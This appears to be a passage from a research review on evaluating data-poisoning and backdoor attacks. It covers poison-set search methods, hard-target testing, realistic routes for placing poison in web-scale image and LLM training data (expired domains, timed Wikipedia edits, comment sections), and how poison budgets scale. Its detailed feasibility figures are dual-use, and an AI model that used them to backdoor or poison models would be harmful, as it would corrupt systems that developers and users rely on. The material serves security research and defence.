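When the oracle budget runs out, the attacker keeps the audited set with the best measured result. The scorer predicts the victim's loss on the target response instead of the attack success rate (ASR), because 82% of random refusal sets had an ASR of 0%, which gave the scorer almost nothing to learn from.

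Auditing limits the damage from bad predictions, because the scorer only has to get one strong set onto the shortlist and doesn't have to identify the best one. Suppose no prediction is off by more than $\eta$, and the attacker audits a shortlist of the sets with the highest predictions. A set left off the shortlist can be at most $\eta$ better than predicted, and a set on it can be at most $\eta$ worse, so the best audited set is at most $2\eta$ below the best proposed one.

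Refinement is useful because random sets give the scorer little information about exceptional ones. The 500 initial sets have only about a 1% chance of including any of the top ten out of 500,000. With the same number of queries, training the scorer on audited sets raised the ASR by 3 to 8 points compared with training it on random sets alone.

The table gives results for the smaller versions of the three settings.

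| Selection method | Oracle queries | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | – | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best influence method in each setting | 10 | 42% | 58% | 41% | 47% |
| TRAK variant, more queries | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The main result in *Pick Your Poison* is that SAILS beats the strongest influence methods by 30 points on average, 77% to 47%. But SAILS had 1,500 oracle queries and the influence methods had ten. When the researchers gave a strong TRAK variant 1,500 queries, the lead shrank to 21 points. Even that comparison slightly favors SAILS, because the researchers tried two ways of searching with the scorer and reported the better one for each setting. Either one used throughout would have averaged about 72% or 73%.

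Random search with 1,500 queries also averages 56%. Trying many random sets and keeping the best therefore adds 32 points over the average random set, and SAILS adds another 21. Most of the improvement over a typical evaluation comes from searching at all. Random search did even better in a test with a shopping agent. The attacker wanted the agent to buy one expensive pair of sneakers and could poison two of 200 recorded shopping sessions. Across 750 random pairs of sessions, the median ASR was 0% and the mean 8.5%, but the best pair reached 84%, compared with 91% for SAILS.

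Muhamed and colleagues estimate that 1,500 queries take about 76 GPU-hours and cost $75 to $150. An attacker could afford a search on this scale, so it is hard to dismiss their best sets as ones no attacker would find.

### Earlier searches on images

In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Xia and colleagues had already shown that the choice of examples matters for image classifiers. They ranked poisoned images by their forgetting events, which occur when a model that has been giving a poisoned image the target label switches to another label later during training. Images with more forgetting events were more useful to the attacker.

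Counting forgetting events in a single training run covers only the images poisoned in that run, a small fraction of the candidates. Poisoning many more images at once hardly raised the number of repeatedly forgotten images, because the model then learned the backdoor too quickly. The filtering-and-updating strategy (FUS) therefore works in rounds. It trains a model on a small pool of poisoned images, drops those with the fewest forgetting events, replaces them with random new candidates and trains again. A follow-up, *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023), ran the same loop with other measures, such as the model's confidence after training.

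FUS needed only 47% to 75% as many poisoned images as random selection to achieve the same attack success, according to a summary in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026). But it ranks images individually, so it has no direct way to detect that two of them are redundant.

Learnable poisoning sample selection (LPS), introduced by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, searches the whole dataset instead of a small pool. It treats selection as a contest between a surrogate model with parameters $\theta$ and a mask $m$ that marks which images to poison:

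$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{m}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta, m)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The surrogate trains for one epoch on the current poisoned data. LPS then looks at each class other than the target and picks the images whose loss would rise most if the attacker poisoned them. The idea is that a model able to learn the backdoor from hard images will also respond to the trigger on easy ones. After 15 rounds, the attacker uses the final selection against a victim with a different architecture.

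Zhu and colleagues compared, on CIFAR-100, the three ways of choosing which images to poison. FUS originally added poisoned copies to the dataset, so they changed it to replace the original images, as the other methods did. The table gives the average ASR over three runs at two of their five poisoning rates. SIG is a clean-label attack that overlays a faint wave pattern, and Trojan-WM uses an optimised watermark.

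| Attack | Random, 0.396% | FUS, 0.396% | LPS, 0.396% | Random, 0.99% | FUS, 0.99% | LPS, 0.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 36.74% | 43.60% | 52.02% | 64.81% | 68.34% | 70.45% |
| Blended | 59.98% | 65.75% | 66.94% | 81.47% | 86.14% | 93.29% |
| SIG | 6.09% | 7.80% | 7.01% | 43.95% | not available | 46.43% |
| SSBA | 7.45% | 7.99% | 8.03% | 43.37% | 44.00% | 48.77% |
| Trojan-WM | 68.64% | 75.43% | 84.75% | 91.16% | 93.87% | 99.30% |

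LPS helps some attacks much more than others. At the higher rate, it adds 12 points to Blended, whose results varied by less than one point between runs. The gain for BadNets is about six points, roughly as much as its results varied between runs. LPS used 15 epochs of training in total, while FUS used ten rounds of 60 epochs each.

### When selection methods fail

A selection method that works in one field may not work in another. Lee and colleagues tested several selection methods on CodeBERT, a language model for source code. In one task, the model detects security flaws in code, and the attacker wants it to miss flaws in code that contains a trigger. One trigger is a statement that never runs. Another, constant unfolding, rewrites a number as an equivalent sum.

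Forgetting events were almost useless for ranking poisoned code examples. In the original image experiments, the model forgot 16.9% of poisoned images at least twice. On code, it forgot at most 4.8% of the poisoned examples twice and none three times. With a trigger that renames functions, it never forgot 96.4% of the pool. Because nearly all candidates have the same score, FUS replaces them more or less at random. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the length of training. The image models trained for 60 epochs, whereas finetuning a pretrained code model takes only three to five, which leaves little time to forget. The same problem probably affects other models that need only brief finetuning.

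Their own method scores a candidate by how much the trigger changes the model's support for the target label $y^*$:

$$\left|\log p(y^* \mid x_{\text{trig}}) - \log p(y^* \mid x_{\text{neut}})\right|$$

Here $x_{\text{trig}}$ is the code with the trigger, and $x_{\text{neut}}$ is the same code with the trigger masked or replaced by something harmless. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this method had the highest average ASR for all five triggers on the flaw-detection task. With one of the inserted statements, its ASR was 70.7%, compared with 67.4% for FUS and 60.6% for random selection. An unpoisoned model already passed 56.7% of the same inputs, so poisoning with random selection added only 3.9 percentage points.

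Using a selection method instead of choosing at random sometimes seems to weaken an attack. With constant unfolding at a 0.5% rate, random selection averaged 84.5%, while four published selection methods averaged 57% to 75%. These averages come from only three to five runs, and most varied by eight to ten points, so random selection may not be better than all four. In another task, one of those four methods reached 98% to 100% with every inserted-statement trigger but planted almost no backdoor with constant unfolding. An evaluator who wants each attack at its strongest therefore has to try several selection methods for each trigger, as well as random selection.

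### Judging attacks on the hardest targets

Results also depend on which predictions the attacker wants to change. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, study attacks without triggers, where the goal is to make the model misclassify one particular image. They argue that researchers should judge such attacks on the hardest targets, because an average over random targets mixes easy and hard cases. Using gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes, they tried to induce each of the nine wrong labels in eight separately trained models. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded every time for 59% of the image-label pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

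To find hard targets without running any attacks, they train models on clean data and record how often each test image gets its correct label. Their measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t\right]$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is the $m$-th model after $n$ epochs, $x_t$ is the target image and $y_t$ its correct label. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 models and 40 epochs. An image that models classify correctly from early on has a high EPA and should be hard to poison. The attack succeeded in 47% of trials on the 50 airplanes with the highest EPA and 94% on the 50 with the lowest.

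Some of that gap may come from images that the model gets wrong anyway. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations. Xu and colleagues removed these from a later part of their analysis. EPA is less informative about ordinary images than about extreme ones. In a random sample of 200 airplanes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, although it was −0.51 for bullseye polytope.

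The measure failed on TinyImageNet. For one of the two wrong labels they tried, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of trials on high-EPA images, 84% on medium-EPA images and only 25% on low-EPA images, nearly the reverse of what they expected. They suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the models to learn the dataset well, so the models' predictions during training were mostly noise.

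The argument for hard targets also uses "worst case" in an unusual sense. Muhamed and colleagues look for the choice that makes an attack most successful, whereas testing on the hardest targets measures the attack where it is least successful. If attackers can choose their target, they will pick an easy one, so the defender should worry about the 94%. The 47% is more relevant when the attacker needs one specific image misclassified and can't switch to an easier one. Xu and colleagues advise defenders to protect the easiest targets first.

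They leave out backdoors because how hard a backdoor is depends largely on the trigger. Backdoor attackers normally choose their own trigger, so scoring them on the hardest one would usually understate the threat. Hard cases are still useful for comparing methods, because two attacks that both succeed almost every time on easy targets may differ widely on hard ones.

### Equal search and fresh tests

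The worst-case view can itself produce unfair comparisons if only one attack benefits from a search. The CIFAR-10 results of Zhu and colleagues at a 0.432% poisoning rate show how:

| Attack | Random selection | LPS |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.71% | 85.77% |
| Blended | 75.67% | 87.16% |

BadNets leads by six points when both attacks use random selection. With LPS for both, the two are roughly level, since the 1.4-point difference is well within the variation between runs. A paper that introduced LPS for Blended and copied the usual random-selection result for BadNets would report a five-point win for Blended at equal poison counts, even though only Blended had a search budget.

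Two attacks given the same number of tries can still use different amounts of computing time. Lee and colleagues gave FUS and their own method ten rounds each, but FUS took 4.3 hours and theirs took 56 minutes, because FUS trains a model fully in every round. Muhamed and colleagues used only ten full-scale queries, but they first trained the scorer on about 1,500 small-scale queries, which take less computation. They estimated that the same computing time would allow 120 full-scale queries, so they gave random search that many. SAILS still won, averaging 69% to random search's 52%.

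The query budget can also change the ranking. On SmolLM-360M, TRAK reached an ASR of 36% with ten oracle queries, before SAILS had enough data to train a scorer. Random search overtook that result before 100 queries but levelled off at about 44%. SAILS reached 68% with about 370 queries, and a reinforcement-learning method reached 74% with about 6,500. An evaluator should therefore report the ASR at several query budgets. Even the highest figure is only a lower bound on the worst case, because nobody knows what ASR the best of the $10^{21}$ sets would reach.

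The winning set then needs a test on new prompts, just as the best of several tuned settings does. If 1,500 sets all had a true ASR of 50%, the best would score about 67% on 100 prompts by luck alone. In their main experiments, Muhamed and colleagues avoid this by choosing sets on one group of prompts and reporting the ASR on another. When they attacked Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model, through a finetuning service, they chose the best of ten final sets on the same prompts they used for reporting, so the true ASR is probably somewhat lower than the 72% they report. Random search got 46% with 200 queries, and that figure may be inflated in the same way.

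Testing a poisoned set on new prompts doesn't show whether it works only in one particular training run. The main experiments use full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from all the training data and gives the same result each time. With ordinary mini-batches and five random seeds, SAILS still beat the influence methods on average, but the results varied widely. Doubling the clean data cut the attack success rate to 0% under full-batch training, but some mini-batch runs still reached up to 71%.

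The benefit of selection also depends on the poison count. Muhamed and colleagues used the smallest count at which the attack began to work, where the choice of examples can matter most. At the lowest rate that Zhu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, about three images per class, BadNets' success rate stayed below 1% whichever images they chose. In the flaw-detection task, several triggers worked more than 90% of the time at a 0.5% poisoning rate, even with random selection. The gap between 20% and 80% therefore reflects the effect of selection near the threshold, and it would probably be much smaller with far more poison.

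A strong set for one victim model may be ordinary for another. The researchers tested ten sets that SAILS had chosen for LLaMA-3-8B on nine other models, along with ten random sets for comparison. The best SAILS set beat the best random set on six of the nine models in the refusal and compliance settings, but on only four in the command setting.

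## The case for testing only what a plausible attacker could do

The search that Muhamed and colleagues ran is cheap, but a real attacker's main obstacle would be access. Every query used the victim's own model and clean data, and someone who posts text on the web in the hope that a company will scrape it has neither. Researchers who favour realistic tests argue that a comparison should rank attacks by the danger they pose to systems people actually train. On this view, a test should give the attacker only powers that a real attacker could have.

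An attack does harm only if the poisoned examples reach the training data, the victim deploys the trained model, and the backdoor works in that model:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{placed}) \times P(\text{deployed} \mid \text{placed}) \times P(\text{works} \mid \text{deployed})$$

A published ASR estimates only the last factor. Suppose one attack works 90% of the time but requires getting thousands of mislabelled images into a carefully checked dataset, which attackers manage one time in a hundred. Another works 40% of the time but requires only a few hundred web pages, which attackers manage one time in ten. If the victim deploys the model in both cases, the second attack is more than four times as likely to succeed overall (4% versus 0.9%), despite its lower ASR.

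### Attackers that exist only in experiments

Cinà and colleagues criticised the field's threat models in 2022, writing that nobody knew how well attacks designed for the worst case would work against production systems. Some studies of attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy had assumed that the attacker controls almost the entire training set, which makes success unsurprising.

Attacks on a single photograph, such as feature collision, had a less obvious advantage, because researchers tested the poison on the same image file they had optimised it for. A camera would never produce that exact file again, since the light and angle change, so the attack might fail on a second photograph of the same object. Few backdoor studies had varied these conditions either. Gu and colleagues were an early exception, sticking a Post-it note on a real stop sign, but they tested only one photograph.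 Cinà and colleagues recommended limiting what the attacker knows and how much data the attacker controls, and testing against real applications whose owners try to defend themselves.

The 2025 review of 183 papers on backdoor defences suggests this advice had a limited effect. Abad and colleagues found that about 73% of the papers tested their defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10 (in their conclusion, they write that these papers used "only" those datasets). About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common attacks were still BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and only nine papers measured how hard the attack was to notice. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to get around it. That is low for security research, but it doesn't support the claim in the review's introduction that such tests almost never happen.

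Small datasets make defences look better. When Abad and colleagues tested defences on MNIST, NAD and PDB cut the ASR to between 10% and 18% and kept clean accuracy above 90%. On ImageNet-1K, NAD badly damaged the model's accuracy and PDB failed completely. Only Metasift removed the backdoors there and left a usable classifier. The researchers ran every defence with its default hyperparameters, which they acknowledge probably underestimated several of them.

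*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers took their descriptions of attackers from older work on classifiers, and that these descriptions do not fully suit models that generate text. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues make a more specific complaint about the middle factor in the equation above. They argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the poisoned model keeps its abilities and otherwise behaves reasonably. If it doesn't, the developer will notice and never release it.

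They planted backdoors in six open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using the kind of low-compute finetuning most experiments use. Many of the resulting models had obvious faults. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by −7.5 to +10 points from that of a model finetuned on clean data. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests in response to a trigger word also did so in response to many unrelated words. In one of them, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle of more than 12,000 candidates. A high ASR in such a model partly reflects general damage, which an evaluator can detect by testing random words alongside the trigger.

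Whether a developer would reject these models depends on what the developer checks. Accuracy on the other three benchmarks barely changed, so the models might have passed a routine test of abilities. The planted triggers were also hard to find. Hughes and colleagues tried several methods, the best of which recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while two others never did. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep simple backdoors as a baseline for defences, arguing that a defence that fails on these will probably fail on subtler ones.

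### How much data an outsider can place

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker has already changed the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would do this and what it would cost. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. When a domain name on the list expires, whoever buys it can choose which pictures later users receive. In 2023, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures, for $60 a year.

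This was far more than some attacks require. In a simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in a local copy of the collection and trained a model on it. The model misclassified one chosen image in 60% of attempts. This shows that an outsider could place enough data to affect a model, but because the attack had no trigger, it doesn't show that a backdoor would have worked.

Their second route was Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but datasets use periodic snapshots, and an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot will reach a given article. By editing each article just before then, an attacker could have poisoned an estimated 6.5% of English articles. The estimate ignores bans and limits on the rate of editing, which would probably stop an attack on that scale.

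The domain route also affects which labelling rule is realistic. Abad and colleagues describe clean-label attacks as more realistic, and they are probably right for a small dataset that people inspect. But someone who buys an expired domain can put a picture of a frog under a caption about an airplane, even though they cannot change the caption. Nobody will check hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs by hand, and Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on such data do not need to be subtle. Requiring correct labels would therefore understate the danger to a model trained on scraped images.

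These estimates are now several years old, and the targets have changed. Six of the datasets now publish hashes, fingerprints that show whether a picture has changed, and Carlini and colleagues added a way to check them to the most popular download tool. However, the check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who insisted on a match would have lost more than half of the available pictures.

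For language models, the amount of poison an attacker seems to need has fallen. The simplest backdoor makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports success with 0.001% of the pretraining data and estimates that Wikipedia alone could supply up to 0.27% of the data for OLMo, an open language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports planting the same kind of backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 documents, though 100 were not enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. The 250-document result does not show that so few documents could teach a much larger model a complicated behaviour, such as leaking private data.

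Could an outsider get 250 documents into a training set? The most detailed estimate comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who looked at comment sections. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in the saved pages and ran the pages through the software that prepares training data for OLMo. The chance that poison aimed at a random page ends up in the training data is

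$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{filters keep the page}} \approx 0.0013$$

At this rate, placing 250 documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages have nowhere to post a comment, so an attacker who tried only pages that allow comments would need about 6,300, if the crawler visits all of them. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements, because their text never reaches the version of the page that the crawler saves.

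The figure of 250 may not apply to comments, however, because the documents Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, the gibberish poison disappeared, but about two-thirds of the comments that made false or biased claims kept their meaning.

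Later training can also weaken the effect. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, with the poison making up 0.1% of the training tokens. This raised the rate at which a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company by 19 points, but only 2.6 points remained after finetuning on clean instructions. In a model with 65 million parameters, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. This fits the argument of He, Xing and colleagues (2025) that data cleaning and several stages of training make it hard to poison language models reliably. But the comments contained no trigger, and a backdoor may last longer because clean finetuning data has no examples of how to respond when the trigger appears.

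Nobody has produced comparable estimates for finetuning data, which Muhamed and colleagues and BackdoorLLM poison. Companies often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how feasible this is. The first factor in the equation is therefore least certain for the language-model attacks that are easiest to compare.

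### Published poison cannot be recalled

Once a victim has downloaded the poison, the attacker can no longer change it, but the victim can still choose a different model or training recipe. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, where the "attackers" are ordinary people trying to protect their privacy. Two programs, Fawkes and LowKey, make small changes to photographs before a user posts them. If a company scrapes these photographs to train a facial recognition system, the system should then fail to recognise the user in unaltered pictures, without needing a trigger.

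Earlier work treated this as a one-round game in which the user alters the photographs and the company trains a model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a game with many rounds, in which the user posts new photographs each round and the company keeps all the old ones. Suppose the user applies alteration $A_j$ in round $j$. If the company finds a training method in a later round that resists $A_j$, it can train on the photographs it had collected by round $j$ and ignore everything newer. Faces change slowly, so the old photographs remain useful. The user's alteration must therefore defeat every training method the company might later find.

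The experiments used photographs of 530 celebrities, 20 of whom took turns as the user. The programs raised an ordinary recognition model's error rate for the user from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then took the role of a company that knows about the programs. They ran the programs on other people's photographs and trained the model to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. After this training, the model recognised protected users as well as it recognised anyone else.

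A company could also wait for better models. Version 1.0 of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the model it was designed to fool, but failed against two others, MagFace and a system built on OpenAI's CLIP. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against CLIP. The dates weaken this as evidence that waiting works, because CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, and MagFace a month before Fawkes 1.0. The programs may have failed because the models were unfamiliar rather than newer. There is clearer evidence that users cannot repair old poison. When half of a user's photographs carried the original Fawkes alteration and half the updated one, the error rate on the model that version 1.0 was designed to fool was only 6%.

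An evaluator comparing backdoors can reproduce this disadvantage by fixing each poison set before choosing the victim's recipe. Many attacks would do badly, as bullseye polytope did against unfamiliar architectures in the 2021 benchmark. An attacker with access to the live model could keep adjusting the poison, but posting on the web does not provide that access.

However, the disadvantage is smaller for backdoors than for privacy tools. A user who wants privacy fails as soon as one company recognises them, so a privacy tool should be judged by its worst result across all future models. A backdoor attacker may need only one vulnerable model, and can keep publishing new poison for later ones. Some developers also cannot rely on old data, because a language model that has to know about recent events needs recent text.

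### When assumptions about attackers expire

Security engineers distrust tests that depend on an attacker's ignorance. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Attackers also learn and share methods, so a limit that was realistic when a researcher designed a test may be out of date by the time someone relies on the result.

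This has already happened with the pretraining of language models. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, that would be 260 million tokens, which made attacks on large models look impractical. But 250 documents were enough, and they contain about 420,000 tokens, roughly 600 times fewer. An evaluator who excluded such attacks as unrealistic in 2024 would have been wrong within a year.

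An attacker's ignorance of the victim's data and methods may not protect the victim much either. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample*, proved that an attacker without full knowledge can plant a backdoor with a single example in linear models and in neural networks with two layers. These are far simpler than the models companies deploy, so the proof suggests a risk to deployed models but doesn't establish it. Graf and colleagues also note that developers of open models publish their data sources and filters, so an attacker can test poisoned text on those filters before posting it.

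It is also unclear who counts as a plausible attacker. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers poison that gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty to someone who wants to seize power. Its possible attackers include a foreign state with skilled hackers, an employee of the AI company, and a misaligned AI system. An employee who can edit the training data doesn't need expired domains or comment sections, and might be able to test poison on the company's own models. A search on the scale of Muhamed and colleagues' experiments is quite possible for such an employee, though unrealistic for a stranger on the web.

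Past incidents are little help in choosing between these attackers. Carlini and colleagues checked two image datasets for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. The real cases that Cinà and colleagues list are cruder. In one, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive statements. But a successful backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that attackers have not tried.

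Realistic limits on an attacker's access are easier to justify than limits on skill. Researchers can count the pages that accept comments or look up the price of a domain, and repeat the measurement when datasets change, but they have no similar way to measure how skilled future attackers will be. A sensible compromise is to choose a specific route into the data, limit the poison to what that route allows, and let the attacker optimise it with any public knowledge and a realistic amount of computing power. These limits would still be rough, because Graf and colleagues' estimate depends on one developer's filters. They also posted nothing on real websites, to avoid causing harm, so they could not measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would have removed.

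## Whether the budget should be a percentage, a count or a number of exposures

An attacker's route into the training data limits how much poison they can add, and researchers can express this limit in different units. Many papers give a poisoning rate, and some give a poison count. A third option is the number of exposures, which are gradient updates (adjustments of the model's parameters) computed from a batch that includes a poisoned example. Two attacks with equal budgets in one unit can have very unequal budgets in another.

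### What each unit holds constant

Let $n$ be the size of the training set, $k$ the poison count, $b$ the batch size and $e$ the number of epochs. The poisoning rate is $k/n$. If the poisoned examples fall at random through the data, the expected number of exposures is about

$$X \approx e\cdot\frac{n}{b}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{b}\right]$$

$n/b$ is the number of updates in an epoch, and the term in square brackets is the chance that a batch contains at least one poisoned example. $X$ is close to $ek$ when poisoned examples are rare, because two of them seldom share a batch. As they become more common, $X$ levels off at the total number of updates, because nearly every batch contains at least one.

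A fixed rate keeps the average share of poison in each batch the same. A fixed count keeps the attacker's work the same, since the attacker has to make and place each example. A fixed number of exposures gives the model the same number of chances to learn from the poison. Four invented studies show how far these can diverge:

| Study | Training set | Poison count | Rate | Batch size | Epochs | Exposures |
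|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 128 | 20 | about 565 |
| B | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 128 | 20 | about 5,650 |
| C | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 32 | 1 | about 86 |
| D | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 32 | 5 | about 430 |

Studies A and B would both report a 1% rate, but the attacker in B places ten times as many examples and gets ten times as many exposures. Studies C and D have the same rate and count, but the victim in D trains on every poisoned example five times. The number of epochs also differs between published studies. BackdoorLLM's shared recipe uses five epochs of finetuning, while Souly and colleagues finetuned their Llama models for one.

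The unit doesn't affect how attacks rank when they all use the same dataset and training recipe, because 1% of CIFAR-10, for example, is always 500 images. It matters when someone compares results from different datasets, or uses a result from a small dataset to predict the result on a large one.

### One percent of different datasets

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* tested whether a given poisoning rate has the same effect at different training-set sizes. It kept the rate at 1% and increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. The table shows success rates in percent for part of that range. Only the last two attacks use a trigger.

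| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 images | 50 in 5,000 | 200 in 20,000 | 300 in 30,000 | 400 in 40,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46 | 63 | 76 | 72 | 80 | 78 |
| Convex polytope | 100 | 88 | 76 | 55 | 43 | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 68 | 92 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26 | 50 | 56 | 59 | 62 | 53 |

Convex polytope beats feature collision by 54 points at the smallest size but loses by 52 at the largest. The two backdoor attacks also switch rank between 300 and 400 poisoned images. Most standard errors are between four and seven points, so clean-label backdoor's six-point lead at 400 could be noise, but its 39-point lead at 500 is too large to be.

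Each attack in this table ran in its original setting, which might explain some of the differences. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in their transfer-learning benchmark, where all four attacks face the same victim. With five poisoned images, convex polytope succeeded 19% of the time and feature collision 2%. With 500, convex polytope succeeded 4% of the time and feature collision 18%, so their ranking still reversed. The two backdoor attacks never exceeded 10% in the benchmark, which is too low to show whether their ranking also reverses there.

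Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a percentage alone is not enough for a fair comparison, and their results show that a count alone would not have been enough for these attacks either. With 250 poisoned images in the benchmark's usual training set of 2,500, feature collision succeeded in 93% of trials and convex polytope in 49%. With the same number of poisoned images in a training set of 25,000, the success rates fell to 14% and 2%. Exposures rose from about 780 to about 5,650 by the formula above, so they don't explain the drop either.

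A likely reason is that clean images counteract this kind of poison. The attacker wants the model to mislabel an unaltered photograph, but clean images of the same class train the model to label it correctly. A dataset ten times larger contains many more of those images. Clean images interfere less with a backdoor that uses a distinctive trigger, because they rarely contain the trigger.

### A near-constant count

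*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) gave early evidence that clean data do little to dilute such a backdoor. Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP-style models, which learn to match images with captions from the web. The poisoned examples were images with a small checkerboard patch, paired with captions about the attacker's chosen class. They trained models on the full dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs and on smaller versions of it.

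With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about as strong in a dataset of 3 million examples as in one of 50,000, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, it stayed strong in datasets of up to a million examples but weakened at 2 million and 3 million.

In this test Carlini and Terzis used a proxy for the ASR, because their earlier ASR experiment had taken about 10,000 GPU-hours, with 32 models trained for each configuration. The proxy score measures how similar the model's representations are for two images that both carry the patch, compared with ordinary pairs. Images with more similar representations are more likely to get the same label, so the score should track the ASR.

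The finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough and 100 are not comes from a much larger test on language models by Souly and colleagues. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each combination of model and dataset size, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each count. A poisoned document consisted of ordinary text followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

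The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked about equally well in both. Both models also learned it at a similar point in training, after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

The researchers judged whether the attack worked by comparing the perplexity of text that the model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish has a high perplexity. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended above 200. The average rise shows that the backdoor exists, but unlike an ASR, it doesn't measure the share of prompts on which the backdoor works.

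### Finetuning

The same pattern appeared in finetuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the ASR, which depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. They also used OpenAI's finetuning service to make GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German when it saw the trigger. The ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

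The Llama experiment doesn't show whether adding many more refusals of harmful requests would have weakened the backdoor. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model was trained to refuse. The data they increased a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which don't teach the model anything about harmful requests.

The researchers also searched for formulas that fit their results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they found

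$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

As $k$ grows, the exponent $0.9^k$ approaches zero and the ASR approaches 1. Solving for the poison count gives

$$k = \frac{\ln\left[\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/\text{ASR})\right]}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

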